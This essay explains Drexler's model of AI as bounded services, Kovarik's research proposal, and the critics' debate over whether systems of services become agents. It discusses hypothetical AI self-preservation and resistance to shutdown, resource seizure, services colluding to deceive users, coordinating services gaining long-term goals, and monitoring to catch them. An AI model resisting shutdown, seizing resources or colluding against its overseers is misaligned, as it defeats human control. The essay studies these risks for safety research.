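# Vojta Kovarik's case for AI services as a research paradigm, and its critics

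## Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services

In April 2020 Vojta Kovarik, an AI safety researcher, published *AI Services as a Research Paradigm* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. The short post introduces a longer document, "Systems of Services as a Paradigm for AI Alignment", which Kovarik wrote from ideas gathered in a collaboration with five other people. The group had meant to study one technical problem from K. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) in detail, but found that they could not yet define the basic concepts or say what the problems were. Kovarik therefore asks researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, to study systems of AI services by defining the terms, building mathematical models and examining the hypotheses that Drexler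 had stated informally. This request is hard to understand without knowing Drexler's report and the older picture of advanced AI that Drexler was arguing against.

### The single-agent picture

For decades, people who wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, mostly imagined a single machine. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

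Later writers used decision theory to describe this machine as an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. They relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under the theorem, an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as though it assigned every possible outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility (the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability). The theorem puts almost no limit on what the agent values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a related claim, which he called the orthogonality thesis, that a system's intelligence and its final goal can vary almost independently of each other, so a superintelligent machine might have computing digits of pi as its only final goal.

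Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already argued that even a harmless-sounding goal like this would be dangerous, because sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, rests on simple means-ends reasoning. An agent will compute more digits of pi if it keeps running and keeps its goal, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or editing that goal. More computers also mean more digits, so it has a reason to acquire computers, energy and raw materials, with no obvious stopping point. The agent needs no hatred or fear of death to act this way. It would treat people as possible threats and, as Bostrom notes, as a source of usable matter.

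Giving the agent a small target does not obviously help. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Each test adds less certainty than the last, but if testing has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it keeps testing and acquiring the means to test.

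Bostrom qualifies this argument by noting that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if resources are hard to acquire or if it faces rivals of similar power. The argument applies most strongly to a single agent far ahead of all others, which is roughly what Drexler means by an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent. Such an agent is one generally capable system that pursues long-term, open-ended goals and, in the classic version, rewrites itself to become more capable.

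### From bounded tasks to general capability

Drexler, who had earlier worked on nanotechnology, had an office across the hall from Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He wrote the report as a series of Google Docs between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. He objected that the rational agent began as an idealized human decision-maker, and that people had applied the idea to machines before anyone knew what advanced AI would look like. By the late 2010s, people could look at actual AI systems, which came out of research and development and performed tasks for somebody.

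Drexler calls these tasks services. The client may be a person or another program. A typical service delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time. For example, a program that identifies a face in a photograph has finished when it returns a name. LessWrong has since adopted Drexler's wording for a typical service as its definition of an AI service, in contrast to agentic AGI, which has open-ended goals.

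If AI will eventually be able to automate every human task, it will be able to automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. Drexler expects this to happen piece by piece. By 2017, researchers had already used machine learning to find better neural-network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define the range of options to search, and Drexler thought that fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time. But each automated piece speeds up work on the others. This eventually produces Good's feedback loop without requiring his machine or any program that rewrites itself, because some tools build better tools, which developers then use in the next round.

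Drexler argues that learning and competence are separable in software. This can be hard to picture because people learn by doing, and so naturally imagine a very capable AI as always changing. Developers can train a system, freeze it, release the fixed version, collect experience from every copy in use and train the successor centrally. In his example, a fleet of N self-driving cars gathers a given amount of driving experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car also falls as 1/N. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. Central development also lets engineers test each version before it reaches the road, which is harder with a machine that keeps modifying itself.

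Drexler treats creating a new service as a task in itself, which other services can perform when someone wants something that no existing service can do. Some can interpret the request and ask the client for clarification. Others propose designs, build and test the new system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. These jobs are bounded too, since designing a system for a stated task, on given hardware and in a reasonable time, does not require open-ended action in the world. Development services are themselves developed by other development services, a regress that Drexler describes as "loopy, not infinite".

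A collection of specialized AI services is general if it can build any service it lacks. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In a talk that shares the title of Drexler's report, Drexler (2018) explained that "comprehensive" plays the role in CAIS that "general" plays in AGI. The word describes a direction of development more than a point at which every task has a service. The report uses the phrase "asymptotically comprehensive", which Drexler admitted in the talk was probably an abuse of the mathematical term.

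### The superintelligent translator

Drexler's favorite illustration is machine translation. Translating a chemistry textbook well requires knowing some chemistry, and translating a novel well requires understanding human motives, so there is no natural limit to how much knowledge would help. In 2016 Google's neural translation system, trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, approached the quality of average human translators. Google researchers then trained one model on 12 language pairs. It had 278 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), no more than the version for a single pair. The multilingual systems encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever language they came from, which Drexler took as a sign that the systems represented meaning largely independently of any one language.

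A successor to this translator might know more history, psychology and geophysics than any human being. It would be superintelligent in Drexler's sense, but it would still be a function that takes in one string of characters and returns another. Once it had returned the translation, it would have nothing further to achieve, so it would gain nothing by surviving until tomorrow or acquiring a second data center. More intelligence would improve the translation without expanding the task. Drexler considers developing the translator a bounded task as well.

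The example shows that a system can have vast knowledge and a narrow job. Drexler thinks a wide range of tasks could follow the same basic model, but he calls the extent of that range an open question. The answer matters because much of what people want from advanced AI, such as running a business, does not look much like turning one text into another.

### Why services might be safer

Drexler's first reason is that services have bounded objectives, and he uses Bostrom's own thesis against him. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have a small, short-lived goal. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. Without such a goal, pursuing power would be wasted effort.

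The agent that makes 32 paperclips has a small target, but that isn't enough to make it bounded in Drexler's sense, because it has no deadline and its objective ignores the resources it uses. Drexler wants the objective to be limited in space, time and scope, and to penalize resource consumption and unwanted side effects. Under those terms, a second round of paperclip inspections would not be worthwhile. Someone has to set the terms, but Drexler thinks they are natural for a service, because clients want results promptly and competition discourages waste.

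The second reason concerns optimization, the process by which training improves a system's performance. Many safety researchers regarded powerful optimization as the source of the danger. Drexler replies that optimizing a system for a bounded task constrains it. He compares this to vehicle design, where a car built purely to win races has no room for passengers and a good bus performs badly on a racetrack. Similarly, an efficient translator will not be able to plan a vehicle's route, because the extra ability would use resources without improving its score. The harder developers optimize for the task, the less room remains for anything else. The components of such a system, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument, too, depends on the objective accounting for the resources a system uses. If the goal is open-ended and resources are plentiful, stronger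 optimization remains as worrying as before.

Drexler denies that a collection of services is equivalent to a single agent. Even if each service behaves like a rational agent, there is no standard way to add their utilities together, and game theory has many examples of rational players jointly producing results that suit none of them. A client who distrusts one service can also consult its competitor or hire a third to criticize both, but assuming that all the services share a single purpose rules out that option. Drexler accepts that services might in principle collude to deceive their users. He thinks developers can make this very difficult by using many different systems, giving each only the information its task requires, and wiping its memory between problems.

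Separate components also make AI systems easier to monitor. Drexler expects neural networks to remain opaque, but their owners can still control what information each one receives and watch which services it uses. A system that organizes food production would be expected to use services for preparing and delivering food. If it started using services for synthesizing neurotoxins, that could set off an alarm without anyone having to decipher the network.

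### The claim that AGI agents add little

Showing that services could be safe would matter little if AGI agents were far more useful, because somebody would build the agents anyway. Drexler addresses this in Section 12 of the report, "AGI agents offer no compelling value". Kovarik singles out this hypothesis for further work.

Drexler considers two arguments that AGI agents are close to unavoidable. One is that self-improving AI will almost inevitably produce them. He thinks the automation of research refutes this, because improvement can happen across many tools with no agent at the center. He adds that any technology that could make an AGI agent improve itself would already be good at AI development before that agent became dangerous, and developers would have every reason to use it openly in their existing work instead of sealing it inside a closed system.

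The other reason given is that AGI agents would be uniquely valuable. Drexler answers that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single service needs every competence, and a general ability to develop services can supply any that are missing. Combining all these competences in one autonomous system would make the engineering harder and remove the independent checks. He suspects that a single agent seems simpler only because its complexity is hidden, although he conceded in 2023 that language models had weakened this part of the case.

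Drexler's definition of CAIS is slightly slippery because it includes services that coordinate all the others and present them to the user through one seamless interface. Nothing an AGI agent could do for a client then falls outside CAIS. Drexler says that anyone who claims otherwise has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible or coherent. The argument in Section 12 therefore depends on feasibility. It succeeds if a collection of specialists can match a single integrated system on cost and quality, which Drexler's critics mostly doubted.

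Drexler thinks AGI agents will probably arrive "unless actively prevented", because curiosity and long-standing ambition will push people to build them and advanced services will make the job easier. He hopes they will arrive late, in a world that already has superintelligent services to help contain them. The services model is therefore partly a recommendation. Drexler says that it describes how developers already work and that they would be wise to continue that way.

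### Agents and dangers within the model

Drexler does not object to agents as such. In the 2018 talk, he said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, plans to some degree and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars meet this description, and he also counts them as services because each trip is a bounded task. He used military planning as a test case. AI could handle fast tactical decisions there, while at the strategic level it would offer commanders options with different trade-offs, for instance between military effect and civilian deaths. Drexler expects commanders to keep that choice because strategy unfolds slowly enough to allow it and powerful people do not like giving up power.

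Drexler's report devotes a section to the risks of the services model. People with bad intentions could use the services. Some applications would threaten jobs or privacy even if no one intended harm, and others would harm people who enjoy them, as addictive games already do. Someone could ask for an AGI agent and get one, or give an adaptive system an open-ended instruction to make money, which Drexler says presents "particularly difficult problems". He also warns that automated research could bring the more ordinary dangers of AI sooner than people expect.

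The remaining risk, and the one closest to Kovarik's interests, is that individually harmless services might interact so that the whole behaves like an agent, though nobody designed it to. Drexler grants that a large system of services would drift toward some of Bostrom's instrumental goals, just as a modern economy accumulates resources and improves its technology without anyone directing it to. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the growth of plants toward light, and denies that they amount to a will. But he also writes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and he leaves the question of when a system of services would become an agent for further study.

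## Kovarik's proposal and the objections in the comments

Drexler left open when a system of services would become an agent, and Kovarik's group found that much else about such systems needed defining first. The group formed in the AI Safety Research Program, which brought students and junior researchers together between October 2019 and March 2020. According to the program's web page, *AISRP 2019*, 44 people applied, each with a research proposal, and the organizers accepted 20. The participants met for five days on a farm near Oxford, where they discussed their ideas with senior researchers and split into six teams. After twelve weeks of remote work, the teams met again near Prague for eight days, and each drafted a technical report.

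Kovarik worked with Cara Selvarajah, Chris van Merwijk, Francisco Carvalho, Jan Kulveit and Tushant Jha. Drexler's report gave them plenty of insight into what advanced services might be like, but less help in using the idea in technical research.

The group later made some progress on narrower questions. Kovarik wrote up the groundwork separately to give other researchers a starting point and, according to *AI Services as a Research Paradigm*, to collect the pieces that had made conversations about the subject more productive. The longer document defines services and tasks, describes ways of modelling them, lists research questions and points to existing fields relevant to them. Kovarik notes that the other five might not agree with all the arguments.

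### A wider class of systems

Drexler mainly discusses comprehensive services, which together would match an AGI. Kovarik also includes systems that fall short of comprehensive ability. Kovarik associates existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, with any AI that radically transforms the world, and a system could do that while still being unable to perform many tasks. With this broader scope, researchers can study services without first accepting Drexler's forecast that a collection of them will become fully general.

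The other change is to include people. Kovarik expects even very advanced AI services to remain closely tied to services that humans perform, and suggests viewing human organizations and institutions as clusters of services. Suppose a bank uses a program to score loan applications while its clerks collect the documents. If the clerks learn which answers raise the score and start coaching applicants, the bank will make worse loans even though nobody has changed the program, and someone who tested only the program would miss the cause.

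The drawback of including people is that once banks, courts and governments count as parts of the system, almost any problem in running a society can become a problem for the paradigm. Most of the later argument in the comments arose from this.

Kovarik gives fairly modest reasons for adopting the paradigm. It might reveal new alignment problems and offer a new perspective on known ones. It might also make the subject easier to explain to the public, people in AI policy, and AI researchers outside the long-termist community, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future. Kovarik observed in 2020 that AI took the form of services, so these audiences could start from systems they already knew.

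### Four directions for research

Kovarik first suggests picking technical problems in systems of services and making progress on them, building formal definitions and mathematical models along the way. Kovarik also suggests mapping the hypotheses and assumptions in Drexler's report, then formalizing particular claims. For example, Drexler's claim that AGI agents add little is hard to test when stated informally. A formal version would have to specify what the services cost, how well they perform and what would count as an agent replacing them.

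Kovarik's third suggestion concerns tools and agents. Many people seem to believe that an agent-like AGI and a fully automated, comprehensive system of services could have similar capabilities and yet be fundamentally different kinds of AI. Kovarik thinks people are generally confused about this and asks whether some framework could explain the differences or show that they are not real. In particular, does any formal definition of agency apply to one and not the other? If so, aligning a system of services might mean something different from aligning an agent, and researchers would need to work out what. Kovarik also asks how effective narrow algorithms are compared with general ones, and whether economic pressure will favor generality.

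The fourth suggestion is to connect the paradigm with existing fields. Many problems with AI services will be automated versions of problems those fields have long studied. If a city automates its police, for instance, some legal questions start to look like questions about AI. Kovarik wants people who know both AI risk and the relevant field to tell alignment researchers what the field has already worked out, so they don't reinvent it. He also wants these people to find problems that arise only when the field's ideas are applied to AI services, and bring them to the field's researchers, who could then work on some of them.

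AI ethics is Kovarik's main example of a field that could help, but Kovarik warns that people who first meet an idea in a poor version may dismiss a better one later, and that a clumsy approach could damage the reputation of research on AI risk. Kovarik also mentions the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic person tends to go ahead, even if most of the others think it harmful. Kovarik therefore wants only experienced and well-placed communicators to approach other fields.

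### The abstract model

The longer document also contains what Kovarik calls a "simple abstract model". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a research digest called the Alignment Newsletter, described the model in a comment under the post. Each service takes inputs, produces outputs and has a loss function, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The services connect to one another, and humans may provide some of them. According to a line Shah quotes from the document, the process also generates utilities for the humans.

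Each service has its own loss function, while the utilities belong to the people whom the whole system affects. Suppose one service writes product descriptions, another decides which products to show first, and developers train both to increase sales. Both can improve by their own measures while customers end up with things they regret buying. An engineer who inspected either service alone would find it working as designed.

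Shah was surprised that human utilities mattered in the model, then found that Kovarik never used the model in the document. The model therefore serves as notation for later research and yields no results. Kovarik did not want readers to treat it as the center of the text, and thought the examples and the method for classifying research questions mattered too.

### Definitions that include agents

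Shah's first objection concerned the model's underlying definitions. According to Shah, the document attributes the shortage of research since Drexler's report to the difficulty of formalizing the concepts of task and service, so better definitions were a large part of what it had to offer.

Shah quoted an informal definition in which a task has an initial state and one or more desired end states, and accomplishing it means causing the world to go from the initial state to one of the end states. Shah pointed out that becoming supreme ruler of the world meets this definition, because it starts with somebody else or nobody ruling the world and has a clear end state. Yet it is close to a textbook case of what people fear from an agent. Twitching randomly also qualifies, although it is useless. If both are tasks, systems that perform them count as services.

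Kovarik accepted the twitching example, replying that twitching seemed a perfectly valid task and a "twitch-bot" a valid service, though one that nobody would want to build or pay for. This is reasonable, because a definition of "tool" can be sound even if it covers bad tools, and researchers can ignore services that no one wants.

The supreme ruler example is harder to dismiss, because somebody might well want that service. Drexler's conditions include bounded time and resources, which are missing from the definition Shah quotes. These bounds would exclude an endless pursuit of power, but they would still allow a request to take over the world within ten years on a fixed budget. To exclude that request, the definition would also have to limit how much of the world the service may change.

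Such limits are hard to write down, as another of Shah's corrections illustrates. Kovarik had described the frame problem, an old problem in AI, as the difficulty of identifying which consequences of a task are important. Kovarik corrected the passage after Shah replied that the difficulty is almost the reverse. By default, a description of an action leaves out its consequences, so someone has to go through the laborious work of specifying everything that should stay the same. For example, if the task is defined only as a finished house on a certain plot, a builder who floods the neighbor's cellar has still accomplished it.

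Kovarik then suggested that the problem might be the definition of a service, not the definition of a task. Suppose the task is to build Kovarik a house that he will like. A service-like builder could ask some routine questions, choose a matching design and follow a standard procedure, calling on other services for each part of the work. Kovarik could also imagine a builder doing the same task in a very agent-like way, but did not describe one. Such a builder might investigate the client's habits, lobby the council for a better plot and outbid rivals for materials. It might even change the client's taste so that a cheap house pleased him, since the task requires only a house that he will like.

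Both builders start from the same state and reach the same end state, so no definition that mentions only those two states can distinguish them, which supports Shah's complaint. The builders differ in how they choose their steps and how far they will depart from a routine to get the result. Shah had no strong opinion on whether the definition of "task" or of "service" was at fault, and objected only that together they missed the essential difference between a service and an agent. Shah preferred the intuitive notion of a task but admitted to not having a much better definition.

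One alternative is to define a service by how people make it. In an earlier summary of Drexler's report, the Alignment Newsletter describes a service as the system researchers get when they consider a problem, define a range of possible solutions, write an objective and use an optimization technique to find a system that performs the task. This definition is closer to how developers work, and it explains why nobody will make a twitch-bot. But it does not separate services from agents either, since researchers could follow the same steps to produce a system that seeks power. A definition that does so probably has to describe how the system behaves while it works, which leads back to Kovarik's question about a formal account of agency.

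No one in the thread argued that services must turn into agents.

### Economists or AI researchers

Shah also objected to the document's list of research questions. The topics included unemployment, system maintenance, blackmail and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret from incidental signals such as how long a computation takes. To Shah, the questions looked like parts of the much larger question of how to design a good society that can handle technological development, and most were not specific to AI or to CAIS.

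Michael Dennis, another AI researcher, answered that this was the main point of CAIS, which turns many AI safety problems into problems of making a good society. Researchers can now study those problems even in scenarios that contain only AI systems, and they can ask how humans managed to make one. Dennis wrote that human society did not turn out well for everyone by default, and that getting it to function took much work and many failures. A society of AI systems might fail less often if its designers learned from that history.

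Shah agreed that the problems deserved attention from this perspective but did not think the people working on them had to be AI researchers. Dennis replied that writing laws, norms and contracts for AI systems would not be enough, and that somebody would also have to make the systems interact the way people do under laws and contracts. Dennis thought someone without a background in AI research would have "no hope" of solving this because they could not understand how the systems would interact.

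Dennis may have had in mind something like a fine. A fine deters a company because the company wants to keep its money. It doesn't deter a trained service unless developers build the fine into the service's objective, and even then they have to test whether the service follows the rule or finds a way around it. Both steps require knowledge of how training works. But "no hope" is too strong, because economists who design auctions already write rules for automated bidders, and some of them understand the software quite well.

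Kovarik suspected that Shah and Dennis were imagining different situations. Dennis seemed to mean the parts of a system that consist mostly or entirely of AI. Kovarik thought that setting those up well would require both AI researchers and experts in the area being automated. Shah seemed to mean the mostly human parts of society, and how they would keep working as automation spread. Kovarik would not turn to AI researchers to deal with unemployment either.

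This division removes much of the disagreement, but it works less well for the mixed systems the document was written to study. In the bank example, the fault comes from how the clerks and the scoring program interact. A manager could change the clerks' incentives or a developer could change the program, but neither could choose sensibly without knowing about the other.

Kovarik also defended the breadth of the list. Some of the problems were deliberately not technical, because unemployment caused by AI might indirectly make people less safe. Kovarik wrote that it would be better not to be in a war or civil war while trying to finish building AGI, and that more AI services would magnify most of the problems or add new aspects to them. Kovarik granted that the list might still be too broad and too loosely tied to AI.

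Kovarik then asked how avoiding death and large losses from AI would differ from designing a society that can cope with increasing automation, if an AI system never turns into an agent-like AGI. Kovarik offered the question as a prompt for thought and did not fully endorse it. If there is little difference, much of AI safety in a world of services would consist of problems that look like social policy.

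Shah's answer was partly about terminology. Shah thought these were real problems that someone should work on, but would not call them technical AI alignment, and would look for economists or political theorists to work on many of them. Shah somewhat wished that Kovarik had written the document without AI safety researchers in mind.

### Correlated failure and the newsletter

Shah posted a planned newsletter entry in the comments, and Kovarik thought the opinion in it might suggest that the document described no technical problems. Kovarik named several, including the unwanted emergence of agency, the spread of errors from one service to another, and correlated failures, in which several services fail together. Other problems had important technical components, such as those that arise when a system, its users or its environment change.

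Correlated failure is the easiest way to show why some of this work needs people who understand AI systems. Suppose three AI services check a fourth one's work, and each misses 5% of its errors. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same error 0.0125% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), or one error in 8,000. If they always fail together, they will all miss 5% of errors, or one in 20, and the extra checkers add nothing.

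Even a small overlap in what the checkers miss matters. Suppose all three miss the same 1% of errors, while their remaining misses are independent. About 1% of errors will then get past all three, roughly 80 times as many as with fully independent checkers. A fourth checker with the same blind spot would barely help.

The individual error rates are not enough to determine which of these cases applies. Someone has to run the checkers on the same errors, compare what they miss and look for a cause, such as shared training data. Someone then has to build a checker without that weakness. An economist could explain why every company buys the same cheap checker, but finding the blind spot is a job for people who study the systems themselves. Shared blind spots also matter for Drexler's argument, because he relies on services that check one another.

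Later work on AI alignment raises the same concern about safety techniques. Each technique fails under some conditions, so safety researchers increasingly combine several in the hope that some will work when others fail. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that how well this works depends on how correlated the failures are.

Kovarik conceded that such problems might not be specific to AI. Engineers at nuclear plants, for example, also have to worry that a single flood will disable both main and backup power. But Kovarik expected many problems outside AI to become problems for AI researchers once the relevant work was automated. Kovarik also thought that most classical AI safety problems would reappear in systems of services, either inside individual services or across the whole system. The document mentions this only briefly, because Kovarik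 did not yet know how to translate problems about agents into problems about services, or how far doing so made sense.

The newsletter went out before Shah saw these comments. Shah apologized, accepted that the entry had overlooked the technical problems, and revised the version on LessWrong. In the new summary, Shah covers the classification of research as well as the list of problems, giving the example of whether researchers assume one human or many, and presents the abstract model as a basis for future work. Shah's opinion changed less. It now mentions preventing correlated errors, but only as another example of the agenda's breadth, alongside unemployment and blackmail. Shah added that the problems might well be important, but still expected that people from many different fields would tackle them best.

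## Whether systems of services turn into agents

*AI Services as a Research Paradigm* extends Kovarik's question about economic pressure towards generality by also asking whether the pressure might favor an agent-like AGI. Other writers were already arguing about this before 2020, and they sometimes meant different things when they predicted that services would turn into agents.

People who say that systems of services will turn into agents might mean that integrated agents will do the same work better or more cheaply, so customers will abandon services. They might mean that a coordinating service, which divides up a task and assigns the parts to other services, will acquire long-term goals. They might also mean that the system as a whole will behave like an agent although none of its parts does, or that somebody will build an agent out of services or use services to engineer one. An argument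 for one of these claims often gives little support to the others. For example, showing that a company will replace ten programs with one better program doesn't show that anything will acquire a long-term goal.

### The cost of keeping people involved

The best-known argument that agents will outcompete other kinds of AI is the independent researcher Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay argues against "Tool AI", an idea Holden Karnofsky put forward in 2011. Such a tool works out which action would be best and shows the result to a person, who decides whether to act on it.

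But people are slow. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, even an infinitely fast program would make the process only twice as fast. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, and the gain from removing the person grows. People can also start to make the results worse, as in Gwern's example of chess played by teams of humans and computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the human players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

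Gwern also argues that agents learn better. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will improve faster if it can choose to see more cats. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly because it could explore positions that no human game had reached. Gwern adds a short proof based on the fact that an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The agent should therefore do at least as well as any tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

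These arguments are stronger against Tool AI than against Drexler's model. Gwern points out that people would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. But Drexler counts a self-driving car as a service, even though nobody has to approve each turn of its wheel. The argument about learning also relies on a very broad idea of action, which includes a neural network weighting some words in a sentence more than others. Drexler's translator can do that and still be a service. The short proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool and ignores the resources each requires, although Gwern accepts that more flexible systems are harder to build and can need far more computation to train.

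Running a company is a harder case for Drexler, because the job has no natural end. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) imagines a chief executive who receives strategic advice from one AI system and has another carry it out. Once the executive can no longer improve on the work of either system, the company has no reason to keep them. Ngo expects the narrow systems to merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

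Drexler expects executives, like military commanders, to keep choosing among the options that AI suggests. He does not think this has to take long, because an executive can pick from a menu quickly and people can approve fast responses in advance. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike.

Rohin Shah, the newsletter writer who later criticized Kovarik's definitions, made a similar reply to Ngo in 2019. Shah compared the executive to a driver who follows nearly every instruction from Google Maps but checks that the road isn't closed. Ngo answered that the AI would then be the real chief executive, and the human would be like a board of directors with a finger over the stop button. Shah thought people have quite a lot of control over chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have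 over a superintelligent agent.

The two describe much the same arrangement but disagree about how useful a board is. The chess example suggests that a board may add very little, since a person who cannot tell a good option from a better one only causes delay. But chess players all want to win, while a company's owners may disagree about what they want, or may not know until they see the options. In those cases the human can contribute something that the AI lacks.

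In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) modelled two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045 to estimate how much money is at stake. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive but cannot replace them. In "Agent World", AI agents are perfect substitutes for human workers, each does the work of one to ten people, and they can multiply as computing gets cheaper. Across 1,000 simulations with varying assumptions, Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). By 2045 its economy was, on average, about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World outperformed Agent World in about 2% of the simulations, in which the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

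A minority of simulations with explosive growth raise the average. If Agent World and Tool World grew at their median rates of 4.6% and 2.0% a year, Agent World's economy would end up only about 1.65 times as large. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are already safe and that the economy adjusts without friction, and does not offer the results as predictions. Tool World usually falls behind, as one would expect, because the model limits it by the growth of the human population.

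The two economies differ in whether AI can replace human labor, which matters more for the argument about services. Drexler expects services to automate research and most other work, so an economy of comprehensive services could have much of Agent World's advantage without an AGI agent. The gap that Sytsma calculates is a reason to expect AI to replace people, but it is little evidence about whether one integrated system or many services will replace them.

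### One system or many

Ngo sums up the objection to Drexler's model as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

The second half depends on how well tasks divide. Ngo gives the example of writing the critique itself, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed during the writing. Ngo could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that writes essays. Ngo also points out that humans use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar abilities, it may be cheaper to build one system that has them all and can pick up new tasks quickly.

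Ngo accepts that advanced AI may have parts, but objects to requiring that people specify or even understand them, because training can find arrangements that people would not think of. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and we could learn nothing from the label about whether the whole was safe.

Shah shared this doubt and based it on the recent history of machine learning. In end-to-end training, developers train one system to go from the raw input to the final result, without designing the steps in between. By 2019 this approach had beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, and Shah thought the same was happening in robotics. Shah therefore expected modular systems to come first, because they need less data and computing power, and integrated systems to replace them one task at a time.

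Drexler replies that a single agent would also have to coordinate work and develop new abilities, as a system of services does, but this complexity would be hidden inside it. He also asks what it would mean to train one system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research, which have different inputs and measures of success. Separate training can also have advantages. Children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them on playgrounds, so a driving system could learn more about this behavior from a separate model of human behavior than from road data alone.

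The playground example is weaker than it looks because developers could also train a single system on both roads and playgrounds. Drexler thought this unpromising because AI systems at the time struggled to transfer what they had learned even between similar games. This was reasonable in 2019, but it depended on a limitation that could disappear. Drexler later revised part of his view.

Shah and Ngo agreed that their disagreement came down to how well tasks can be decomposed. A made-up example shows why this is hard to settle in general. Suppose a task passes through 20 services in turn, each of which succeeds 98% of the time, and one failure ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the task succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98^20), so customers would choose an integrated system that succeeds 75% of the time.

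If the owners add a check after each step that catches and repairs half of the failures, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole chain about 82%, so the services do better. The two approaches succeed equally often when each step succeeds about 98.6% of the time. A difference of well under one percentage point per step can therefore determine which kind of system people buy.

The result also depends on things the example leaves out. The checks cost money, and a check that shares a service's blind spots will catch few of its failures. A chain of 40 services at 99% each would again succeed about 67% of the time. But a customer may accept a lower success rate if the services show where something went wrong. Ngo's essay raises a different problem, because checking each step does not help if the important information never gets from one service to the next.

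Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put forward a similar dilemma in 2022. Soares expects developers who split AI into separate services either to miss "the heart of intelligence", which would make the services irrelevant, or to end up with enough general intelligence in one service to bring back the whole alignment problem. Soares also expects undivided AI systems to become overwhelmingly powerful before people with narrow services can prevent it. Soares wrote this as a reply to an imaginary Drexler, warning that the real one may differ, and did not try to give the full argument.

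In a discussion of the "open agency architecture", a later proposal for dividing advanced AI into stages, a defender accepted that one stage would contain a great deal of general intelligence. Developers would direct it by writing a formal specification of what they wanted and checking its output against a mathematical model. Another participant objected that Drexler had never assumed that the services' intelligence must be limited, and that his argument was about how easily collusion between intelligent systems breaks down. Both participants accepted that a single service may be extremely capable, but denied that this makes the division useless. The first reply depends on somebody writing a good enough specification.

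Even if AI systems turn out to be integrated rather than modular, they need not be agents with long-term goals. Shah separated these two questions after exchanging emails with Drexler. He disagreed with Drexler about whether AI will consist of transparent modules or opaque, integrated systems. But he thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would still specialize in bounded tasks rather than search broadly for long-term plans. For example, a translation system trained end to end is highly integrated, but it stops when the translation is finished.

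### The service in charge

The service most likely to acquire long-term goals is the one that manages the others. Ngo argues that combining services to perform unfamiliar tasks takes a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. Developers would probably also have to train the coordinating service over very long episodes, the periods over which its performance is scored, so that it could carry out complex plans. If it pursued goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them.

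Drexler would split the manager's job into bounded tasks, as he does with the job of developing services, and Shah gave the same reply. Ngo had anticipated this reply and asked whether a divided manager could compete with a single one. A divided manager might well do the job worse, since a manager is useful largely because one mind keeps track of the whole.

Shah also emphasized limited time horizons. Ngo asked whether a service with a bounded goal would seize extra resources if it saw a way to do so. Shah answered that it would, but hoped it could not seize and use very much before its time ran out. For example, building a data center would not help a coordinating service that has one hour to plan a day's deliveries, but breaking into computers that are already running might. A time limit therefore rules out only slow schemes, which is why Drexler also wants the objective to penalize resource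 use and unwanted side effects.

A system that manages a ten-year construction project has no need to survive after the building opens, but being switched off during those ten years would interfere with the job. Shah noted in 2019 that all existing training techniques produced systems with bounded horizons, and that it was unclear how anyone would use them to produce anything else. Shah still worried about inner optimizers, which are trained systems that search for ways to achieve a goal of their own. That goal may differ from the one the developers trained for, so a time limit in the training objective would not necessarily carry over to it.

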